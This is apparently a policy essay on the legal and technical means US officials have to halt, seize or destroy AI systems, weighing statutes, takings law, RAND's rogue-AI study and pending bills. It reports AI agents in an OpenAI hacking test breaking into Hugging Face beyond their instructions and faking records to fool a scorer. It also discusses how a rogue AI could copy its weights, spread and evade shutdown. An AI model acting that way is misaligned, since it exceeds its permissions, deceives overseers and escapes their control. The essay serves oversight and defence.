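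Prosecutors can seek forfeiture to make the government the owner of seized property, which a search warrant alone does not do. The hacking statute allows forfeiture of personal property used in the crime, which could include servers but not the building that houses them. The government has to prove its case in court, an innocent owner can often defend a civil claim, and the Eighth Amendment bars a forfeiture that is grossly out of proportion to the offense. Forfeiture is far too slow to stop an incident, but it can permanently remove equipment afterward.

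### Destroying drones, but not data centers

Congress has expressly authorized agencies to destroy one kind of autonomous machine, drones. The Pentagon may do so under 10 U.S.C. 130i, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments under 6 U.S.C. 124n. When an unmanned aircraft threatens a protected facility or mission, trained personnel may warn its operator, jam its signal, take control of it, seize it or use reasonable force to "disable, damage, or destroy" it. They do not need the owner's consent or a warrant. In late 2025 Congress renewed 124n and allowed trained state and local police to use similar powers.

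Without these statutes, officers who shot down a drone could be committing a federal crime, because the law treats drones as aircraft and forbids destroying them. Jamming a drone or taking control of it could also violate hacking and wiretapping laws. Congress therefore had to exempt certain officials from those laws when they protect certain places, such as nuclear weapons bases, prisons and large public events. The FBI has used its authority at Super Bowls. Neither statute mentions who built the aircraft, so officials could act against a contractor's drone that strayed toward a protected base just as they could against a hobbyist's.

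Both statutes cover only aircraft. The drone boats that collided in Navy trials would fall outside them, and no comparable statute covers a data center. However, the statutes let officials act against an unmanned aircraft *system*, which by definition includes the components that control the aircraft. If a model on a remote server were steering a swarm toward a base, government lawyers could try to stretch that definition to include the server. But the definition comes from aviation law and seems meant for radios and control stations. A judge would probably be reluctant to read it as permission to destroy a data center that also houses other customers' computers, particularly when officials could shoot down the drones instead.

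Congress has written a broader destruction power into animal health law. Under 7 U.S.C. 8306, the agriculture secretary can seize and destroy animals to contain a disease, and generally has to pay owners the animals' fair market value. Congress has not enacted an equivalent for model weights or servers.

A president might claim that the constitutional power of the commander in chief includes defending the country against a sudden attack. That argument would be strongest if a foreign state had taken over the data center and people were about to die, and weak if the agent was only stealing files and an FBI team could unplug it. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids using the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, so the military should not be the first to respond.

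### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, even temporarily. The government took over coal mines in 1943 to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the government owed one company for losses from running its mine. The two plant seizure statutes also require the government to pay a fair rental, and the Communications Act requires compensation for the use of communications facilities.

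Copying a model's weights could also be a taking, even if the company kept the original. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A frontier model's weights are valuable largely because nobody else has them, so a government that seized a copy and gave it to a competitor might owe the company compensation for the value the weights lost, not just for the hardware.

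The government does not always have to pay for property it destroys in an emergency. On December 31, 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, American soldiers demolished oil terminals there to keep the enemy from using them. The government later paid the companies for fuel and transport equipment but refused to pay for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the Supreme Court sided with the government by seven votes to two. It compared the demolition to pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a town. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that when the government sacrifices one owner's property for everyone's benefit, the public should bear the cost.

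A data center about to fall into an invader's hands would fit *Caltex* closely. A malfunctioning agent in peacetime would fit less well, although the fire analogy does not depend on war. The Court said that each case must be judged on its own facts. The most important fact would probably be whether officials could have stopped the agent by disconnecting it. If they could have, a judge would have more reason to make the government pay for the destroyed property.

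Owners rarely get compensation when police seize their property as evidence. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held a distributor's drugs as evidence until they expired and became worthless. A federal appeals court held that the government owed the company nothing, even though it was innocent. AI chips also lose value quickly, so a cloud provider could suffer a similar loss if its servers were held as evidence for two years.

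An order like the June export letter is harder to classify as a taking, because the government never took possession of Fable 5. Courts usually weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Short restrictions on use seldom qualify as takings. An 18-day interruption could cost a developer substantial revenue without giving it a good claim for compensation.

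### One emergency: an agent attacks from an American data center

| Power | Who uses it | Trigger | Main limits | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the contract and recover property | Contracting officer | Default, or the government's convenience | Does not cover the company's own weights or servers | Routine |
| Emergency directive | Homeland Security | Threat to an agency's systems | Binds civilian agencies only | SolarWinds software, 2020 |
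| Export license requirement | Commerce | Risk from foreign users; emerging technology | Does not stop domestic use; reach over remote access disputed | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act order | President and delegated agencies | National defense | Aimed at supply; expires December 11, 2026 | Priority orders routine; threatened against Anthropic |
| Plant seizure, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | President, through any agency | Company fails to fill a military order | Must operate the plant for production and pay rent | None known |
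| Plant seizure, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | President, through the defense secretary | Actual or imminent war, and refusal of an order | Military supplies; must pay rent | None known |
| Closing or controlling communications | President | War or threat of war for wire; any proclaimed emergency for radio | May not cover AI processors | Wartime powers |
| Blocking foreign property | President, usually through Treasury | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Requires a foreign interest in the property | Routine sanctions |
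| Search warrant | FBI, with a judge's approval | Probable cause of a crime | Specified places and items | Servers seized in 2011; hackers' tools deleted in 2021 |
| Forfeiture | Justice Department | Property used in a crime | Court proceedings; owner's defenses | Routine |
| Destroying a drone | Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and some police | Threat to a protected site or event | Unmanned aircraft systems only | Large public events |

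Suppose a Pentagon contractor runs an AI agent on rented servers in a Virginia data center. Late one Saturday night, the agent starts attacking a city water utility's network. The utility calls the FBI, but nobody at the contractor answers the phone.

Most of these powers would be of little use that night. The Pentagon could send a stop-work order, but nobody at the company would read it. An export letter would not restrict a domestic agent, and the plant seizure statutes apply only when a company has failed to fill a government order. Treasury could freeze property in which a foreign party has an interest, but the cyber emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 concerns attackers abroad. The president could close the cables under the Communications Act only if there were a war or threat of war.

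The quickest solution might need no government order. The data center's owner probably has a contract that lets it suspend a customer who is attacking other people, so the FBI could ask it to disconnect the servers. The utility could block the traffic at its own end. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor and defend their own systems, but it does not allow them to damage someone else's. That protection expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

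If the owner refused, the FBI could telephone a judge for a warrant. It would present the utility's logs as evidence of unauthorized access and explain that a person might have directed the agent or knowingly left it running. The judge could also order the owner to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge make a telephone company help with surveillance under the All Writs Act, which allows courts to issue orders that make their other orders effective. Disconnecting a rented server is much less burdensome than writing new software, which the FBI demanded in the Apple case.

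If the attack were about to contaminate the city's drinking water, federal agents could probably enter and disconnect the machines without waiting for a judge's approval. Counter-drone statutes would not authorize them to destroy the machines, and they would have little reason to do so after disconnecting them, unless they feared that someone would restart the AI agent.

A warrant must describe the place federal officers will search and the items they will seize. The contractor, which isn't responding, is the most likely to know which servers the AI system is using and whether it is also running elsewhere. The data center's owner may know which servers the contractor rents, but not which of them the system is using or whether it is running anywhere else.

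## Whether taking the hardware would stop the system, and what it would cost

Disconnecting the contractor's servers in Virginia would end the attack on the water utility only if the agent was not also running elsewhere. How likely that is depends on the kind of system.

Jamming the radio link to a drone or drone boat may not stop it, but seizing or wrecking the vehicle will. The same software is still on the rest of the fleet, though, so if a recent update caused the fault, the operator has to ground every vehicle that received it. If a remote model is steering a swarm, it can still redirect the other drones after one is shot down.

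An agent that uses a hosted model usually has two parts. One is a program that keeps track of the task, holds the passwords and operates the tools. The other is the model, which the program queries over a network, often on another company's machines. Stopping either part stops the agent. The least disruptive way is for the developer to cancel the account's access key, which takes seconds and doesn't affect other customers.

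Taking the whole model offline by force is much harder. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers. If the FBI seized the servers at one site, the developer's software would probably send requests to another. The developer can take a model offline far more easily, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

Officials who know all the sites could also cut the power, but doing so could disrupt the electric grid. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that hackers could make a single data center's demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the local grid. An emergency cutoff could cause a similar drop unless the operator shut the data center down in stages.

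### Copying a model in 13 minutes

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each one in one byte. The weights then take up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit network link carries ten billion bits a second, so it could transfer a copy of the weights in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. To run, the copy needs to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. A single server with eight 192-gigabyte accelerators has 1,536 gigabytes, enough to hold the weights and leave about a third of the memory free for the work in progress.

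These are round numbers for illustration. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer would take nearly 27 minutes and the copy would need two such servers. At half a byte, the transfer would take under seven minutes. In any of these cases, an FBI agent could easily take longer to reach a judge by telephone than the system would take to transfer the copy.

A thief, or an agent trying to copy itself, would also need permission to read the files and a way to send them out. Most agents have neither, because they only send questions to the model and receive answers. The accounts of the 2026 break-ins describe agents stealing credentials and data, not their own weights. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to strengthen the security that protects weights. If the machines that store the weights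 could send out only 100 megabits a second, the same theft would take about 22 hours, which gives someone a chance to notice.

Even if nobody has stolen the model, seizing one data center leaves many lawful copies elsewhere, which the warrant for that site doesn't cover. The developer keeps the original and presumably has backups. Cloud companies may host the model for their own customers, and the Pentagon may have a copy on its classified networks, possibly inside another contractor's software.

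Whether those copies are dangerous depends on what caused the attack. If a hacker hijacked one agent, officials have no reason to shut down the others. If training left the model prone to breaking into networks, every copy has the same tendency, and the Pentagon would have to decide whether to keep running its own copies.

### RAND's study of a rogue AI that has spread

The worst case is an AI system that has already spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government.

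The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. The servers might well survive, since a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. The pulse might still disable the power grid, which people depend on as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike.

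Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would be very hard. Officials could try to make the large backbone networks withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, but most of those networks are probably outside the United States. Disabling the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, is more feasible because nine of the 12 organizations that run them are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses would not need them. Cutting cables at the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points would disrupt most traffic, though private and satellite links would remain. Any of these methods would stop hospitals, banks and emergency services from communicating, and would leave the AI on machines it had already reached.

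Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin," would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. Another would find the system and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A program independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also be hard to control.

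Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention therefore matters most. His conclusion does not cover local physical measures, which he deliberately left out. He writes that where officials can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centers would likely be better than a nuclear pulse. He also assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from able to do so, because OpenAI could end their runs itself.

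### The best case for physical measures

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's study, is more hopeful about physical measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). He starts with what an AI system needs to keep operating at a global scale: data centers, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Officials do not have to outsmart the system if they control something it needs.

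His recommendation depends on whether a system is resisting its operators. If many agents are out of control because they react to one another too quickly for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Companies and governments could install these now without much political difficulty. If a system is deliberately working against its operators, he recommends a planned series of increasingly harsh steps, from isolating particular machines to, at the extreme, shutting down power and production.

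Gruetzemacher thinks that even after containment, officials would have to find and remove any dormant copies of the system before lifting the restrictions, because a system that resists might leave copies on other devices and start again when the power returns. He also accepts that the harshest measures could themselves be catastrophic, since a long power failure would cut off life support equipment.

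The copying example supports his approach better than it seems to. A terabyte fits on an ordinary disk, but a copy does nothing until it is run. Running the model at one byte per parameter takes more than a terabyte of accelerator memory, and servers with that much are expensive, use a lot of electricity and mostly sit in data centers whose owners are known. Investigators could therefore look for machines able to run a stolen copy instead of searching every place one might be hidden. This would work least well for rented computing, because an agent with stolen credentials might use a legitimate customer's account.

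Controls built into the chips could close some of that gap. Gruetzemacher proposes hardware that requires cryptographic authorization before an autonomous system can operate. In a data center, for example, an accelerator might need a fresh signed permit every few hours to keep running large models. If officials stopped issuing permits, copies would stop wherever they were, and even a very intelligent model could not guess a well-made key. Other proposals would have chips report their approximate location to help governments track where large models could run.

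Chips made before such a rule would lack the feature, and a foreign manufacturer could leave it out. Whoever issued the permits would also control much of the country's computing, which raises again the objection that foreign spies would target a government off switch and officials would be tempted to misuse it. Chip controls would therefore be most useful on machines the government buys for itself, where it can require them in the purchase contract and keep the keys.

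### Keeping the evidence

Destroying the hardware could make an AI system harder to stop, because the servers may hold the only record of where else it went. The servers' logs are the obvious place to look for leftover keys like the ones that let later agents back into OpenAI's repaired service. If officials destroyed the servers before checking the logs, they might stop one group of agents but miss keys that a later group could use to get in.

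Logs also help show who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as a National Security Council committee responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. In the Virginia example, the logs could show whether a foreign hacker, a contractor's employee or nobody had told the agent to attack the utility, and each possibility would call for a very different response.

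Investigators may need the weights as well. They could run the model on the same instructions to see whether it repeats the attack, and then test whether a fix works. The developer's own copy would usually be enough, but if an intruder had altered the copy on the seized server, only that copy would contain the change.

Officials should usually disconnect the network first, then copy the memory and disks, and turn off the power last, because a computer loses the contents of its working memory when it shuts down. If the agent is changing the chemicals in a city's water and officials can't disconnect it, they should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence. Any model weights they keep would need strong protection, because the foreign services that the developer was trying to keep out would want them too.

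### What it took to remove Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude gives some idea of how disruptive it is for the government to lose an AI system it relies on. It was a mild test, because staff had six months to make the change and the software kept working in the meantime. Even so, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that one official conceded Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes a senior official who predicted that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle."

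By March, some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing the work by hand in programs such as Excel, an official says in Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of the prompts and automated workflows in the Maven Smart System, and a source said the company would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

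Commands had also adapted Claude to their own work. A defense official told Defense One (2026) that the military had spent hundreds of hours training the model, and that a model trained on a command's combat data would outperform a new one. The court record describes the Pentagon's copy of Claude as static, so "training" may mean that staff had built prompts and data connections around it rather than changed its weights. Either way, the military would lose that work if it switched models. The same official insisted that the switch would not affect operations, because U.S. Central Command had many other AI tools.

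It is unclear when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that on September 10 Emil Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago." On October 5, more than seven months after Hegseth set his six-month deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had used Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran. The roughly 10% of classified work that had not moved when Michael spoke might explain some of this use, though the BBC's sources described Claude as still widely used.

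Technical difficulty only partly explains the delay, since people who like a tool and expect to get it back have little reason to replace it quickly. Reuters found that some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and that a chief information officer at one federal agency expected a settlement before the deadline.

The replacements may even be better than Claude. Michael says Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find Grok much faster, though he has an interest in saying so. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In late October Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. None of these sources cites a test of the models on military tasks.

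An emergency halt would be much harsher. A unit that suddenly lost its model would not have seven months to move its workflows, and it might be in the middle of an operation. Since the Pentagon never had to do without Claude overnight, its experience probably understates how disruptive a sudden stop would be.

### Backup sites and second suppliers

Michael concludes that the Pentagon should not have relied on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic." Having several suppliers clearly helps if one withdraws or officials have to halt one company's model. It helps much less if the second model is only nominally available. Someone has to certify it, connect it to the same data and regularly run real work on it, or the unit will discover its faults during an emergency.

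Some failures would affect every supplier at once. If Maven itself stopped working, having models from several companies would not help. Models from different companies can also share a flaw, such as cheating on tests.

| What goes wrong | Second site with the same model | Second supplier, tested in advance | Staff who can do the work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data center loses power | Helps | Helps if it uses other data centers | Slow substitute |
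| A supplier withdraws its hosted model, or officials halt it | No help | Helps | Slow substitute |
| Training has made the model unsafe | No help | Helps only if the other model lacks the fault | Slow substitute |
| A shared platform such as Maven fails | No help if it fails at every site | No help | Slow substitute |

A second site protects against physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Full protection means duplicating everything, including the power, cooling and AI hardware. The group estimates that by 2030 the United States needs to invest at least $500 billion more in AI computing than currently projected, plus $2 billion in physical and cyber defenses.

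Duplicate sites also make a system harder to stop. If software automatically moves the work to another state when a drone hits one building, it will do the same when the FBI disconnects that building. Agencies could avoid this by requiring an off switch that reaches every site, including backups, and testing it when they test the backups.

Doing the work by hand is the only fallback that doesn't depend on a model, and it may be disappearing. One official told Vincent that he had given his team an "edict" not to bring him anything they had not run through AI at least once. He wanted them to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but a team that never works without AI will be slower when it has to. Regular drills without the system would be an easy precaution. They would also make a halt easier to order because, as Gruetzemacher argues, decision-makers are more willing to authorize a shutdown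 when they know the harm will be manageable.

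## Oversight options for AI contractors compared

Drills and spare suppliers make it easier to halt a faulty AI system, but officials still need to know about the fault and have a lawful way to act on it. Several bills in Congress address one or both of those needs. The Pentagon can also write requirements into its contracts, while the White House has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. Congress had passed none of the bills compared here by mid-November 2026, and any it has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

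### Making contractors report problems

On September 29, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill covers companies that have or want Pentagon contracts totaling at least $100 million for AI systems or services that use them. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or use a model from a company that did. The bill could cover Palantir through this last provision, because its Maven software runs on other companies' models.

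The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Contractors would have to explain how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights from theft or tampering. They would submit this information with each bid and certify at least every 90 days that it is still accurate.

Incidents have shorter deadlines. A company would have 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights, and the secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Vincent adds that a company would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of learning that they are material. Contractors would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt.

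The two sponsors seem to worry about different things. In an October letter to Hegseth and the White House budget director, Banks warned that a compromised employee could steal weights or plant a backdoor in software the military uses. He cited a former Google engineer's January conviction for economic espionage, though IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* notes that the letter identified no new case at the Pentagon's suppliers. Gillibrand is more concerned about missing guardrails, and the notification system grew out of a broader bill she introduced in June. This may explain why a bill named after insider threats also covers misbehaving models.

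Neither published account of the bill describes a fine. The Pentagon could presumably refuse to award or renew a contract, and a contractor that knowingly certified something false to get paid might be sued for fraud under the False Claims Act.

The bill's best chance of passing this year is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual law on military policy. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's legislation as already "in the NDAA," but the committee documents do not confirm this. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version of the NDAA on June 15, more than three months before Banks introduced S. 5601. Neither that version's list of acquisition provisions, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), nor the committee's summary of its AI provisions mentions a section on reporting by AI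 contractors.

Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered a milder amendment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats, but expressly makes that guidance optional for contractors. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. Fox may have meant this proposal or something negotiators added later.

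The defense act was still unfinished in November. A July vote to begin debating the Senate version failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes required, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defense spending bill at the same time. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned on November 17 that Congress had very little time before Democrats take control of both chambers. S. 5601 could still become law in December, but its inclusion in the act is unconfirmed.

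Committees in both chambers have also proposed that the Pentagon track its own AI incidents. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program to report, analyze and fix them. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that an incident would include an AI system operating outside its approved guardrails, and that contractors' staff could also report incidents. The Senate committee wants a central repository of incidents. Senator Mark Warner has a separate bill on AI incidents and risks, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*.

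### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the secretary of homeland security act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The bill would cover AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such technology to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

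The first threshold is considerably higher than the 10²⁵ operations Anthropic proposed in June. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training with 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. At that rate, $100 million would buy roughly seven times as much computation. The bill's threshold would also change with cloud prices. If prices halved, a model that had cost $150 million to train would count as a $75 million model and fall outside the bill. The secretary could correct this, because the bill requires new definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

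Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off particular users and shut a model down completely. When writing the detailed rules, CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines this as any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

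- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

The last category is much broader than the second because it requires no deaths or minimum level of damage. Its examples include a system that, without permission, changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights.

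The bill applies only after an incident has happened, so it would probably not have authorized the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 in June. Researchers had shown that they could get around the model's safeguards, but nobody had reported that the model itself had caused such an incident. Officials who wanted to act on a similar warning would still have to use export controls.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then check compliance through audits, records or an on-site inspection. The secretary would also have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

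The appeal process favors the government. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the secretary must lift it, so a short emergency halt could turn into a long ban unless a court intervened.

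Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Either maximum would exceed the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million. A much larger developer might find the lower fine tolerable. Both penalties require notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which would take too long during an attack, but the secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue.

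The bill gives no one the power to seize or destroy hardware. If a company refused to stop an agent, officials would still need a search warrant or another existing power to seize its servers. The duty to preserve weights also prohibits destroying the company's only copy of them.

### The Hugging Face attack under both bills

The attack on Hugging Face in July began during an OpenAI hacking test, so the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing could apply to it. The published draft is timestamped July 13, the last day of the attack. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week later, so the exclusion could hardly have been written with this case in mind.

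OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of ExploitGym, which was clearly a structured test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment," and that agents inside another company's live systems were no longer in one.

The wording favors OpenAI. The bill excludes red-teaming and "other" structured testing, without requiring that the other kinds take place in a controlled environment. A court might still read the exclusion narrowly, because otherwise a developer could avoid an emergency order by pointing out that its runaway agents had started in a test. Lieu could fix the problem by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment. Break-ins during training might already count, because the exclusion does not mention training.

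If the exclusion did not apply, the attack would probably qualify as a loss-of-control scenario, because the agents were told to use one specified flaw and instead set about breaking into another company. The attack would be harder to fit into the other categories. The public accounts describe no deaths and no damage close to $100 million, and the agents faked records mainly to fool the automatic scorer, which is probably not a monitoring mechanism.

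OpenAI could also argue that the research model behind most of the attack had earned no revenue and was never for sale. But if the revenue test applied to each model separately, every new model would escape the bill until it had been on sale for a full calendar year. It makes more sense to apply the test to all of a company's large models together, and to let the secretary order a covered company to stop any of them.

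Even on that reading, no order could have prevented the attack, because no covered incident had clearly occurred beforehand. OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, after it halted all use of the research model on July 25. An official who learned of the link on July 20 might have ordered OpenAI to stop the model sooner.

The reporting bill is a better fit. OpenAI's 2025 award was worth up to $200 million, so the company would meet the $100 million threshold if contract ceilings count. Neither account of the bill mentions an exclusion for testing. An attack by hundreds of agents, some running on a commercial model, looks like conduct a supplier would have to report within seven days, by July 27. The 72-hour deadline is less certain to apply, because officials might not consider the theft of code from a civilian company an acute national security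 risk.

By then, however, Hugging Face had announced the break-in, so a report would have given the Pentagon details it lacked but little warning. If OpenAI had treated the earlier alarm, on June 27, as material, it would have owed a report by July 4, a week before the attack began. But its on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop, and people who decide that are unlikely to call the alarm material. The bill would therefore work better if the Pentagon's regulations listed events that always count as material, such as any agent reaching the internet from a closed test.

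A timely report would not necessarily have helped Hugging Face either. Reports under the bill go to the Pentagon, and neither account describes a duty to warn potential victims. The bill could also miss a developer that the Pentagon has expelled. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, but the company would not have to report under the bill if it neither has nor seeks large Pentagon contracts. Another contractor that used Claude might have to report what it knew, but it might know very little.

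### What the Pentagon can require by contract

The Pentagon can use contracts to demand better conduct from its suppliers without a new statute. It can require a new model version to pass government tests before installation and ask for the right to inspect a supplier's records. A contract can also specify who keeps the logs, for how long, and how quickly the supplier must report an incident. If a model runs on a classified network, the logging terms would mostly bind the Pentagon and the contractor running the servers, because the developer can't see what happens there. A drone maker, by contrast, might have to hand over the vehicle's records after every failed trial.

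Trump's June memorandum and the Pentagon's September guidance on software development already contain some requirements of this kind. Congress has also banned some products outright. The Pentagon may not use or buy AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A draft of the same act included security requirements for AI purchases that addressed insider threats, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

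Other proposals would give the Pentagon a better idea of what it is buying. One amendment to the 2027 defense bill, filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would stop the department from buying products that use AI unless the contractor first supplies a "bill of materials" listing their AI components. The contractor would have to provide an updated list within 48 hours of a request. If the Pentagon could have searched such lists in March, contractors might have had less trouble working out which of their products contained Claude. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

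For drones and boats, it also matters whether the armed forces may repair what they own. The Senate committee's bill would require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data and would let troops fix their own equipment when the need is urgent. Depending on the final wording, this might help a Navy crew whose boat has faulty autonomy software. But the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has cast doubt on whether major repair reforms will survive the negotiations, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

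Contracts are a weak substitute for law, mainly because the people who sign them can change them. If a clause delays a model that commanders want, a Pentagon official can waive the clause, and the supplier has little reason to object. Outsiders may never learn of the waiver, because the full OpenAI and Google agreements are not public. The Pentagon may also hesitate to cancel a contract over a late incident report if it cannot quickly replace the supplier, as its slow removal of Claude suggests.

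A contract also usually covers only the work the government is paying for. The ExploitGym run was OpenAI's own test, so an ordinary clause about Pentagon systems would not have covered it. The Pentagon could ask for reports on any serious incident involving a supplier's models, whoever the customer was. S. 5601 would require roughly the same thing. A law would apply equally to every large supplier, and the secretary could not trade it away in a negotiation.

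### Testing before release, and other outside checks

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that Trump's June 2 executive order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give officials access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Stassis reports. A developer may decline to join the voluntary framework but would risk export controls like those of June.

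Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to make the review compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release and again after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

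Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can help but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about classified threats, because an outside tester may be able to measure how well a model writes malware but not know which weaknesses a foreign intelligence service is trying to exploit.

A review before release would still have missed most of the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and would have had no reason to submit. The attack also took place during a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of test a reviewer would want to run, so the NSA would need to contain its tests better than OpenAI, Irregular and the AI Security Institute did.

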